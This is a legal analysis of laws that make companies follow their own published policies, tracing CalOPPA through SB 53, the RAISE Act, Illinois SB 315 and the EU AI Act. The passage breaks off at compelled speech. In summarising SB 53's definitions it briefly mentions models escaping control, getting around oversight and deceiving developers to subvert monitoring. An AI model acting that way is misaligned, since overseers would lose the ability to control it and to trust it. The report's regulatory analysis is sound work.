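# Laws that require companies to follow their own published policies, from California's 2003 privacy act to the frontier AI statutes

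## How a company's own policy becomes legally binding

Some laws leave a company to write its own policy on a subject, then penalise it for breaking that policy. Such a law contains a posting duty, which requires the company to publish the policy, and usually a content list, which names the topics the policy must address. Its distinctive part is the compliance duty, which requires the company to follow the policy. Often the law has no substantive minimum, which is a rule that sets what the policy must require or achieve.

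California's Online Privacy Protection Act of 2003, or CalOPPA, requires websites to publish a privacy policy and follow it. The policy tells visitors what personal information the site collects and who else may receive it. In *Making Your Privacy Practices Public* (2014), the state attorney general's office described CalOPPA as the first law in the nation with a broad requirement for privacy policies, and summed up its demand on website owners as "say what they do and do what they say". California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have since applied the same two requirements to the safety frameworks of the largest AI developers.

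### Before the act

Until 2003, most American websites could choose whether to post a privacy policy. Federal statutes of the 1990s required privacy notices from healthcare and financial firms and from sites directed at children under 13, but not from ordinary online shops. Many companies posted a policy anyway, which the law firm WilmerHale, in *California Requires Online Privacy Policies, Prompting Changes to Websites*, attributed to generally accepted principles of fair information practice. Joe Simitian, the Assembly member from Palo Alto who wrote California's 2003 privacy act, also acknowledged that most legitimate online businesses already had a policy.

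In those years, companies had no general duty to follow their own policies. Anyone who wanted to hold a company to its policy had to bring a deception claim, arguing under a general consumer law that the company's statements had misled people. At the federal level, that law is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Commission enforces and under which individuals cannot sue. Joe Simitian said in his office's announcement of the act's signing, *Simitian Online Privacy Bill Becomes Law* (2003), that the law had been unclear on what recourse people had, and that the only sure course was to "literally make a federal case of the matter".

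His opponents described the same legal position differently. In June 2002, shortly after the Assembly approved Simitian's first attempt, AB 2297, and sent it to the state Senate, Insurance Journal (2002) quoted Bill Gausewitz of the American Insurance Association, who pointed out that individuals could already sue businesses in California for unfair practices. ThinkAdvisor's *California Assembly Passes Web Privacy Bill* (2002) reported his colleague Nicole Mahrt's warning that the bill would make those suits "much easier". The two accounts are compatible, because a customer could sue before 2003 but had to persuade a court that a broken privacy promise was unfair or deceptive. If a statute required companies to follow their privacy policies, breaking the promise would be unlawful in itself.

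An earlier bill, AB 2297, would have required companies to post a privacy policy and follow it, according to the *Simitian Consumer Privacy Package* (2002) from Joe Simitian's office. It passed the Assembly by 41 votes to 26 and cleared the Legislature, but Governor Gray Davis vetoed it. In December 2002 Simitian introduced AB 68, which his office said he had redrafted to meet the governor's concerns. The Senate passed AB 68 by 22 to 13, and the Assembly accepted the Senate's amendments by 42 to 32, according to the bill history in Plural Policy's *Online Privacy Protection Act of 2003* (2003). Simitian said that America Online, then a leading internet provider, had made stopping the bill its "number one priority". Davis signed AB 68 in October 2003, and it took effect on 1 July 2004.

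### What sections 22575 to 22579 require

The act occupies five short sections of California's Business and Professions Code. Section 22575 (FindLaw's text, current as of January 2025) covers any operator of a commercial website or online service that collects personally identifiable information through the internet about consumers who live in California. It applies regardless of the company's size, revenue or location. ;login:'s *OPPA and Web site operators* (2004), an article for system administrators, interpreted the act as covering every site owner in the United States, and presumably the world, who collects data about Californians.

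Section 22577, available on FindLaw, contains most of the definitions. An operator is the owner of the site, so a hosting company that only runs the servers has no duties under the act. A consumer is someone who seeks or acquires goods, services, money or credit for personal, family or household purposes. Personally identifiable information is information that the operator collects online from an individual and keeps in accessible form. It includes names, street and email addresses, telephone numbers, social security numbers and any other identifier that lets someone contact a specific person. It also includes anything else the site collects from a user and stores in combination with one of those identifiers.

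Trade groups argued in 2013 that that last part of the definition covered only what users knowingly typed in. The California Senate Judiciary Committee staff's *Bill Analysis* (2013) rejected this argument because the words "any other identifier" contain no such limit. The attorney general's 2014 guide took the same position and gave device identifiers and location data as examples.

An operator must post its privacy policy "conspicuously". It can put the full text on its homepage, use a link that contains the word "privacy", or use any other working link that a reasonable person would notice. An online service such as a mobile app may use any reasonably accessible means. An operator that has not posted a policy violates this duty only if it fails to post one within 30 days of being notified. Section 22575 gives no such grace period to a company that posted a policy and then broke it.

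As the Legislature passed it in 2003, the content list was short. The policy had to:

- identify the categories of personal information that the site collects, and the categories of outside parties with whom the operator may share it;
- describe the process by which users can review and correct their information, if the operator has such a process;
- describe how the operator notifies users of material changes to the policy;
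- give the policy's effective date.

Every item on the list requires a description, and none limits what the operator may do. An operator with no correction process is exempt from the second item. An operator that collects every category of data it can and passes all of it to advertisers satisfies the first item by saying so in its policy. The list doesn't cover security, how long the operator may keep data, or the purposes for which it may use data. This fits the Legislature's stated purpose for the bill, which was to improve consumers' knowledge of whether a site may disclose, sell or share their information.

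The third item requires an operator to describe how it announces changes to its policy, but the act prescribes no method of announcement and does not limit the changes. It also leaves open whether a new policy governs data collected under the old one. A company can therefore rewrite a promise it finds inconvenient, and under the act the company must then follow the new text.

The Legislature lengthened the list once, in 2013, to require disclosures about online tracking without resolving the disagreement over it. By then the major browsers offered a "Do Not Track" setting, which sends each site a signal that the user does not want to be tracked from site to site. No law required sites to honour the signal, and the Senate committee's staff noted that only a tiny fraction did. The attorney general sponsored a bill, AB 370, that let sites keep ignoring the signal but required more disclosure.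 Under the amended section 22575, an operator that tracks people over time and across other companies' sites must disclose how it responds to such signals, or link to a description of a programme it follows that offers users the choice. Every operator must also disclose whether other parties may track visitors through its site.

Trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that the industry had not agreed on what "tracking" or "do not track" meant. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, had worked on the question for over a year and a half without settling it. The committee's staff replied that a definition was unnecessary because the bill, which they called "fundamentally a transparency bill", only required operators to describe what they did. The Assembly had passed it by 73 to 0, in contrast to the closer votes of 2003, and the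 governor approved it on 27 September 2013, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 370* (2013).

The staff's description is right about the amendment alone, but the compliance duty also binds a site to what it discloses. A site that writes "we do not respond to Do Not Track signals" has met the amendment's requirement and may track as before. If it instead writes "we honour Do Not Track signals", it has also met the requirement, but it must now honour them.

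Section 22576 contains the compliance duty. Section 22578 overrides any city or county rule about posting privacy policies, and section 22579 set the law's starting date.

### Careless breaches, deliberate breaches and blameless ones

*Business and Professions Code section 22576*, as published by Public.Law, puts an operator in violation if it fails to comply with section 22575 "or with the provisions of its posted privacy policy". The quoted words create the compliance duty, and they cover the whole policy, including promises on topics outside the content list. The section also sets a fault standard, which is the state of mind or degree of carelessness that someone must prove before a breach is punishable. The operator must have failed to comply either "knowingly and willfully" or "negligently and materially".

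The materiality requirement applies only to negligent breaches. Suppose an online shop's policy includes the sentence "we delete data after 90 days". Possible breaches of that sentence fall into the following categories.

| | Material breach | Trivial breach |
|---|---|---|
| **Deliberate** | Managers who know of the promise keep purchase histories for years because advertisers pay for them. **Violation.** | Engineers who know of the promise run the deletion job on day 91 because it suits their calendar. **Violation.** |
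| **Negligent** | Nobody tests the deletion job after a change of database, and every customer's records survive for two years. **Violation.** | A carelessly written timer deletes the records six hours late. **No violation.** |

The table does not cover a breach that is neither knowing nor negligent, because such a breach does not violate section 22576. For example, if the shop chose a competent storage supplier, tested the deletions and kept checking them, but a hidden fault in the supplier's system still preserved copies, the shop has not violated the section, no matter how much data survived or how sensitive it was.

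The law can therefore punish a company for deliberately departing from its policy by one day, but not for departing from it by two years through no fault of its own. There is a case for this distinction. The company chose the number 90 itself and could have written 100, so its managers have no good excuse for knowingly ignoring it. Small slips occur in any large system, and a law that punished all of them would mostly catch companies with long and detailed policies.

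The section defines none of its key words, including "knowingly" and "material", either of which could decide a case. "Knowingly" might require only that the company knew what it was doing with the data, or it might require that the company knew this was contrary to its policy. On the second reading, engineers who had never seen the policy could keep data indefinitely without a knowing breach. The prosecutor would then have to prove that the breach was both negligent and material, and could argue negligence on the ground that a careful company tells its engineers what it has promised. "Material" could refer to the size of the departure from the policy, to the harm, or to whether the point would have mattered to a customer deciding whether to use the site. A week's delay in deleting a shopping list is the same size of departure as a week's delay in deleting medical searches, but the two differ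 in harm and in how much they would matter to a customer.

The origin of the fault standard is uncertain. In 2002 Gausewitz had complained that AB 2297 did not distinguish harmless violations of a policy from major breaches that could endanger people's information. The 2003 act does make that distinction for careless breaches, which may have been a concession to the insurers, though this is a guess. Simitian's office mentioned significant amendments and the governor's concerns but did not link either to the fault standard. The Legislature has not amended the section since enacting it in 2003, according to the history note in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023).

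### Where the penalty comes from

CalOPPA specifies neither a penalty nor an enforcer. The law firm Morgan Lewis noted this in *California Attorney General Issues Recommendations on Developing Privacy Policies* (2014) and explained that the attorney general enforces the act through the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), California's general statute against business misconduct. The UCL's central provision, section 17200, defines unfair competition to include any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". Because this definition covers "unlawful" practices, a practice that violates another law also counts as unfair competition.

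If the shop breaks its privacy policy by keeping data past day 90, and does so with the required degree of fault, it violates CalOPPA under section 22576. That violation makes the practice unlawful, which brings it under section 17200. A court may then order the shop to stop and impose a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, according to *Civil Fraud*, the California Department of Justice's summary of remedies.

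The total penalty depends on what counts as one violation, which CalOPPA does not define. If the shop kept 40,000 customers' records too long, the maximum penalty would be $100 million if each customer counts as a separate violation, or $2,500 if the failed deletion job counts as one.

The power to sue belongs mainly to public lawyers. The list in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17204* includes district attorneys' offices, some county counsel and the attorneys of the largest cities, as well as any person who "has suffered injury in fact and has lost money or property". Private plaintiffs can ask for their money back and for an injunction, but another of the attorney general's summaries, *Elder Abuse Laws (Civil - Private Actions)*, explains that they cannot collect damages or civil penalties.

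Private suits used to be much easier to bring. As the California Supreme Court recounted in *Californians etc. v. Mervyns*, any person acting for the general public could sue under the UCL without having suffered a loss, until voters approved Proposition 64 on 2 November 2004. CalOPPA had then been in effect for four months. The insurers had predicted a wave of lawsuits partly because of the rule that the voters removed. A customer seldom loses money when a shop keeps an old address too long, so the loss requirement probably shuts out most private suits over broken privacy promises. CalOPPA itself gives individuals no right to sue over a breach of the statute.

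### The same promise under other kinds of law

The sentence "we delete data after 90 days" can also have consequences under other laws, which are easily confused with a compliance duty. Suppose a customer finds her records still in the shop's database on day 200. The kind of law determines what someone would have to prove.

| Kind of law | What someone must prove |
|---|---|
| Compliance duty (CalOPPA) | The posted policy contained the promise. The shop kept the data longer. It did so knowingly and wilfully, or negligently and materially. |
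| Deception claim | The shop's statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers, on a point that would matter to their decisions. |
| Contract | The promise was part of a bargain between the shop and this customer. The shop broke it, and she suffered a loss. |
| Disclosure-only law | The policy left out, or misdescribed, a topic that the law required it to cover. |
| Prescriptive rule (say, a statute that caps storage at 90 days) | The shop still held the data on day 91. |

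On the facts of day 200, a compliance duty and a deception claim will often lead to the same result, but the results can differ when nobody was misled. Suppose the sign-up page tells every customer, in large type, that the shop keeps records for a year, while the old policy with its 90-day limit is still on the site. A prosecutor would struggle to show that the shop deceived its customers. The shop has still breached its policy, because the test under section 22576 is whether its conduct matches the posted text, and nobody needs to have read that text or relied on it. Timing can also make the results differ. If the shop deleted records on schedule for three years and then let the system lapse, the promise was true when the early customers read it. To prove deception, a regulator has to argue that the statement became misleading later, by staying on the site. Under the compliance duty, it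 is enough that the policy was in force and the shop did not follow it.

A company can also follow its policy and still deceive people. Suppose the fourteenth paragraph of the shop's policy defines "data" as names and addresses only. The shop deletes those on day 90 but keeps a profile of everything the customer bought, filed under her device number. It has arguably complied with the policy, but a deception claim can still succeed because a reasonable person who read the sentence about 90 days would have expected the shop to delete the profile too. Narrow drafting therefore protects a company better against claims under the compliance duty than against claims under the older deception law.

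The compliance duty can also be less strict about fault than deception law. Deception under the Federal Trade Commission Act requires no proof of intent or carelessness, and neither does the "fraudulent" branch of the UCL when a public lawyer seeks a penalty or an injunction. The blameless shop with the faulty supplier has a complete defense to a claim under section 22576, but it would have to contest a deception claim on other grounds, for instance by arguing that a promise to delete is not a guarantee against hidden faults. The UCL's remedies are cumulative, according to the text of section 17205 at Justia, so a prosecutor can plead both theories in one case.

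A company that breaks a contract is ordinarily liable even if it took every care to keep it. But a customer who sues over a broken policy must show that the policy was part of an agreement, which is hard if she only browsed the site, and she must usually show a loss to recover a substantial amount. Only she can bring the contract claim, whereas a district attorney can enforce the compliance duty without any customer's involvement.

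The effect of a disclosure-only law depends on what it requires a policy to contain, and it may cover little. CalOPPA's list of required contents omits storage periods, so without the compliance duty in section 22576, the act would have no bearing on the shop's 90-day promise, whether kept or broken. A prescriptive rule binds both the shop that promised 90 days and the shop that promised nothing, and neither can escape it by editing its policy. Under CalOPPA, the shop that promised 90 days and deleted on day 200 may have to pay, while the act does not stop a shop whose policy doesn't mention deletion from keeping its records forever.

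At about the time California's act took effect, IRMI, a publisher for the insurance and risk trade, reported that similar bills were pending in New Jersey and New York. The closest later counterpart is Delaware's Online Privacy and Protection Act, in force since 2016. It follows California's act in requiring companies to post a privacy policy and in what the policy must contain, and it appears to require them to comply with the policy as well. Nevada's 2017 statute copies less of California's act. It requires companies to post a notice and adopts much of the list of required contents, but instead of a general duty to follow the notice, it penalises knowing and material misrepresentations in it, which is much closer to a rule against deception.

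## What the frontier AI statutes require

California extended the compliance duty from privacy to AI safety with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It is in the same code as CalOPPA, starting at section 22757.10, but covers far fewer companies. *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

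Section 22757.12 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The official summary at the head of the act omits "comply with", so someone who read only the summary would think SB 53 was a disclosure law. The penalty clause, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, confirms the duty to comply because it covers a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

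### What a framework must contain

The act defines a framework as a set of documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Harm that builds up over thousands of small incidents therefore doesn't count. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

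The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects:

- incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practice;
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
- applying mitigations on the basis of those assessments;
- reviewing the assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
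- using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations;
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new public report;
- protecting unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- organising the company so that it carries out these processes;
- assessing and managing risk from its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

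Like CalOPPA's content list, this one specifies the topics a company must address but lets the company decide what to commit to on each. A developer could probably satisfy the item on third parties by writing that it uses none, much as a website can comply with CalOPPA by disclosing that it ignores Do Not Track signals. The act may set a very low minimum, because a document stating that the company does nothing about catastrophic risk would hardly count as a protocol to "manage, assess, and mitigate" it. The act gives no indication of how much more a framework must contain.

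The Legislature weakened this part of the bill before passing it. According to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier version required a safety protocol that "describes in specific detail" matters such as the developer's testing procedures. The final version requires a framework that "describes how" the developer "approaches" its subjects. The change also affects the duty to comply, because it lets developers write vaguer commitments, which are harder to break. If a developer writes "an outside laboratory reviews our biological-weapons tests before every release", it breaks its framework by releasing a model before the laboratory has finished. If it writes "we involve outside experts where appropriate", it has still described an approach, but it is hard to think of a release that would clearly break that commitment.

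### Changes, redactions and public reports

A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is stronger than CalOPPA's rule on changes, but it only requires the developer to explain the change. No official has to approve it, and the act sets no standard for the justification. For example, a developer may delete the promise about the outside laboratory and explain that the reviews were slowing down its releases.

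The 30 days also make it unclear which version of a framework binds the developer during that period. SB 53 binds a developer to "its own" framework, without the word "posted" that CalOPPA uses for a website's policy. If a developer drops the outside review from its framework on 1 March, releases a model without one on 5 March and publishes the new text on 30 March, it could argue that it was following its amended framework on 5 March. The attorney general could answer that the duty to publish a framework never lapses, so the version on the website is the one that counts. The second reading fits the act's purpose better, but the text does not settle the point.

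Developers may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted material for five years. The compliance duty applies to the framework and has no exception for redacted passages, so developers presumably must keep the commitments in those passages too, although no outsider could tell whether they had.

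A developer must publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large frontier developer must include summaries of the risk assessments it conducted under its framework, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework. It can put these in a system card, the technical document that developers already tend to publish with a model. Outsiders can then compare the report with the framework and see, for example, if the developer promised an outside review in its framework but mentioned no outside reviewer in the report.

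The act also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their management of it. Large frontier developers may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks either. The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

Much less information goes to the state, and the public sees almost none of it. Large frontier developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow and does not include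 a skipped laboratory review. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring can count without any injury, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The attorney general will therefore probably learn of most breaches from the developers' publications or their staff. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation of the act, including a breach of the framework. It also requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give the reports to their officers and directors every quarter.

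### A breach needs no fault

Unlike CalOPPA, SB 53 has no fault standard for breaches of the framework. A developer is liable if it "fails to comply". The severity of the violation affects the size of the penalty but, on the act's wording, not whether a violation occurred.

The good-faith exception does not fill this gap, because it applies only to statements. Suppose a hidden fault in the first developer's release system gives customers access to a model six hours before the laboratory signs off. The managers check the release log, which looks normal, and announce that the company followed its framework. The exception protects the false announcement but not the early release, even though nobody was careless and the lapse was trivial. The same release would not be a violation under CalOPPA's wording.

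The newer law is therefore stricter as written, but a few things soften it in practice. The attorney general can decline to sue over six hours, and a court can set a tiny penalty. A court might also hold that substantial compliance is enough, though the act doesn't use that phrase. The developer also chooses the wording of its framework. If it promises to "take reasonable steps to obtain an outside review before release", that promise contains a fault standard, and the attorney general would have to show that the developer's steps were unreasonable.

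The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Like CalOPPA, the statute does not define what counts as one violation. If the developer released ten models without the promised review, the maximum might be $10 million, or $1 million if a court treats abandoning the review as one violation.

The penalty clause, section 22757.15, also applies only to large frontier developers. A company below the revenue threshold that trains a frontier model must publish transparency reports, report incidents and avoid false statements, but it faces no penalty under that section for violating these requirements.

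Public lawyers enforce CalOPPA through California's Unfair Competition Law, and they might be able to enforce SB 53 the same way. Only the attorney general can seek a "civil penalty described in this section" under SB 53, but a separate clause preserves remedies under existing law. A district attorney could reasonably argue that the Unfair Competition Law therefore still covers breaches of SB 53, including a developer's breach of its own framework. The developer could reasonably reply that the Legislature gave enforcement to one official in order to keep the others out.

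### The bill that Newsom vetoed

In 2024, a year before SB 53, the Legislature passed SB 1047. Like SB 53, it would have made developers write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy and implement the protocol as written. It would also have set a minimum standard by requiring reasonable care to keep a model from posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and by barring developers from releasing a model that posed such a risk. Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* says the bill drew criticism for "heavy-handed mandates".

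After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, which reported in June 2025. SB 53 was meant to implement its recommendations. California State Assembly committee staff described the new bill as "much narrower than its predecessor", with a "very light-touch approach". SB 53 retains the idea of care only in its opening findings, where the Legislature says that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care", and the operative sections do not require such care.

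SB 53 and SB 1047 would treat some releases differently. For example, a developer's tests might show that its new model gives real help to someone trying to make a pathogen, but somewhat less than the developer's framework sets as the threshold for extra safeguards. If the framework therefore permits release, and the developer releases the model and reports the results truthfully, it has complied with SB 53. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued that the release was unlawful because the remaining risk was unreasonable, and a court would have had to judge whether the developer's threshold was good enough.

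### New York's two versions

New York had a rule of that kind on paper for about three months. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE (Responsible AI Safety and Education) Act as the legislature had passed it in June. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* described the bill as primarily a transparency measure that also prohibited developers from releasing a model they determined would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That version set the threshold for critical harm at 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

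Hochul and legislators had agreed to replace the text, and they did so through S8828, which became law on 27 March 2026 according to the bill history at LegiPlex (2026). The amendment, printed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the December article and substitutes a near copy of SB 53. It drops the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, cuts the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they were, and moves the start date to 1 January 2027. The December version was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, so it may have been in force briefly in March 2026 before the amendment repealed it.

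2025 descriptions of the RAISE Act are therefore out of date on the point most relevant to this report. New York now requires companies to post a policy covering ten listed subjects and to follow it, but sets no substantive minimum. The subjects and the rules on annual review, changes, redactions and false statements are the same as California's. The duty to follow the policy again has no fault standard.

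New York's statute requires more explicit frameworks than California's. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California's requires a description of how it "approaches" them. The sentence "we involve outside experts where appropriate" might pass in California but fail in New York because it gives too little detail, even if the practice itself is adequate. The framework would then be non-compliant, and the attorney general could seek a penalty without proving that the developer broke a promise.

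New York also requires faster reporting. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York's article has no whistleblower section, unlike California's law.

The amendment creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers. The office receives incident reports and confidential risk summaries, and publishes a list of registered developers. From 2028, it also reports each year on incidents and any changes it recommends to the act. Large frontier developers fund the office.

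The statute gives this office and the attorney general separate powers to impose penalties, though published accounts disagree about which of them does so. Under section 1427, the attorney general can sue a developer that fails to publish a compliant document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or does not follow its own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Under section 1428, the office can act on its own, after notice and a hearing, but only over registration, so it cannot fine a developer for failing to follow its framework. Every large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The office may charge $1,000 for each day that a statement is missing or false, and may collect unpaid assessments.

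Under the act, a developer may not operate without filing a statement of its names, addresses, owners and contact people. This requirement resembles a licence, but the office has no stated power to turn a developer away because its models are dangerous.

The office can also make rules to implement the act, and it may consider further reporting and publication requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks. It could perhaps use this power to specify what "in detail" means. It would have to stretch the power to require a particular threshold or safeguard. The legislature granted the power for "safety and transparency", but it had just removed the safety standard from the act.

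### Auditors in Illinois and California

Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) dates the signing to 6 July, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) dates it to 7 July. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework duty and the audits start a year later.

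The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's content list, including the weaker verb "approaches". Its 72-hour deadline for incident reports and its penalties of $1 million and $3 million follow New York's law, and its whistleblower protections follow California's. It also introduces an annual audit. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later, the developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance with the framework section, including the duty to follow its own framework.

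The developer chooses the auditor and pays it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can insist that it read them on the premises and take no copies. The auditor's report must describe:

- whether the developer has substantially complied;
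- any material deviations, with an explanation of each and recommendations for better compliance;
- the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff real authority over compliance;
- the methods of the audit and any conflicts of interest.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If either asks to see the report, the developer must give them access but may still redact it on the usual grounds. The audit clause therefore does not guarantee that the state will see the whole report, though the attorney general can presumably obtain more in a lawsuit.

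An auditor would very likely catch the skipped laboratory review, which outsiders might never notice if the developer's public report were vague enough. But the auditor has no mandate to judge whether the framework is any good, and can certify that a developer perfectly followed a framework that permits the release of a model that helps people make pathogens. A developer can also receive a report of substantial compliance and still be liable, because Illinois, like California and New York, penalises any failure to comply.

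According to summaries that CalMatters collected, an earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required a similar audit every year from 2030 to determine whether a developer had substantially complied with its own protocol. The Legislature removed the requirement before passing the bill.

In September 2026 California enacted two laws that regulate AI auditors but do not require the developers covered by SB 53 to hire one. Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A press release by the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, describes a "voluntary flexible framework" under which the state's Government Operations Agency oversees independent verification organisations with proven expertise. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its companion, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity,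 CIO Dive reported.

SB 813 allows these organisations to check AI systems for compliance with state law. SB 53 is a state law, so a developer could ask one of them to verify that it has followed its framework. According to a California State Assembly committee's analysis, an earlier version of the bill also provided for assessments against an "advanced safety standard". In such an assessment, the assessor could find fault with a framework even if the developer had followed it fully. But a developer that expects a bad result does not have to commission an assessment, and these accounts of SB 813 do not suggest that failing one would breach SB 53.

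### Where a regulator can judge the framework

The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires suppliers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", a term that covers large-scale harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how companies can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

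Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to write and implement a safety and security framework, much as SB 53 requires. They also agree to make the framework "state of the art". They must state in advance what level of risk they will accept, justify that level, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Each company sends its unredacted framework to the Commission's AI Office, which regulates these models.

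The AI Office can therefore tell a company that its framework is not good enough, which no American official can do under the state laws. It can object that a threshold is not properly justified or that the safeguards have fallen behind those of other companies. The AI Act gives the objection legal force, and it binds companies whether or not they sign the code. A company that does not sign has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a company to reduce a risk and restrict a model's sale. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent infringement.

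A company that signs the code still chooses its own risk levels, and the code does not list capabilities that a model must not have. The AI Office gains a right to dispute the company's choice, but how useful that right is depends on whether its staff can win an argument with the company about the company's own model.

### The laws compared

| | CalOPPA | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
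|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company must follow its own policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | Yes, if it signs the code |
| Detail required | Description of listed subjects | How it "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | How it "approaches" the same ten | Enough for the AI Office to assess |
| Substantive minimum | None | None | None | None | Must assess and mitigate systemic risks |
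| Fault standard | Knowing and wilful, or negligent and material | None for breach of the framework | None for breach of the framework | None for breach of the framework | Intent or negligence, for fines |
| Required outside check | None | None | None | Annual audit, from 2028 | Review by the AI Office |
| Incident reports | None | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident |
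| Maximum penalty | $2,500 per violation, under the UCL | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Who can seek it | Attorney general and certain local public lawyers | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| In force | July 2004 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, in stages | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

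### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override all three state laws by passing a law on AI safety. Under the doctrine of pre-emption, a valid federal law displaces state laws that conflict with it or that it expressly overrides. SB 53's closing provisions allow for this, and the act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to strip it from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told his advisers to draft a federal law to override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the order's effect on state laws depends on the courts and Congress. States have kept legislating. In a September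 2026 release on SB 813, McNerney justified the law by saying that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks itself. No federal statute appears to have displaced the state laws by early October.

The states have also planned for federal rules that work alongside their own. California and New York let their agencies accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting in place of the state rule. Illinois would treat a developer that meets a designated federal standard as complying with the whole act, to the extent that it meets that standard, but only if the standard requires independent audits. A federal rule could therefore replace the compliance duty in Illinois without pre-empting state law.

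The effect of an actual pre-emption law would depend on its wording. Bills of this kind often leave general consumer law in place. If Congress overrode only AI-specific state laws, a developer that broke its published framework would no longer breach SB 53, but a state could still bring a deception claim if the framework had been misleading.

### Compelled speech

The other threat is the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Courts are fairly tolerant of laws that make a business disclose plain facts about its products, but much stricter with laws that make it express an opinion on a disputed subject.

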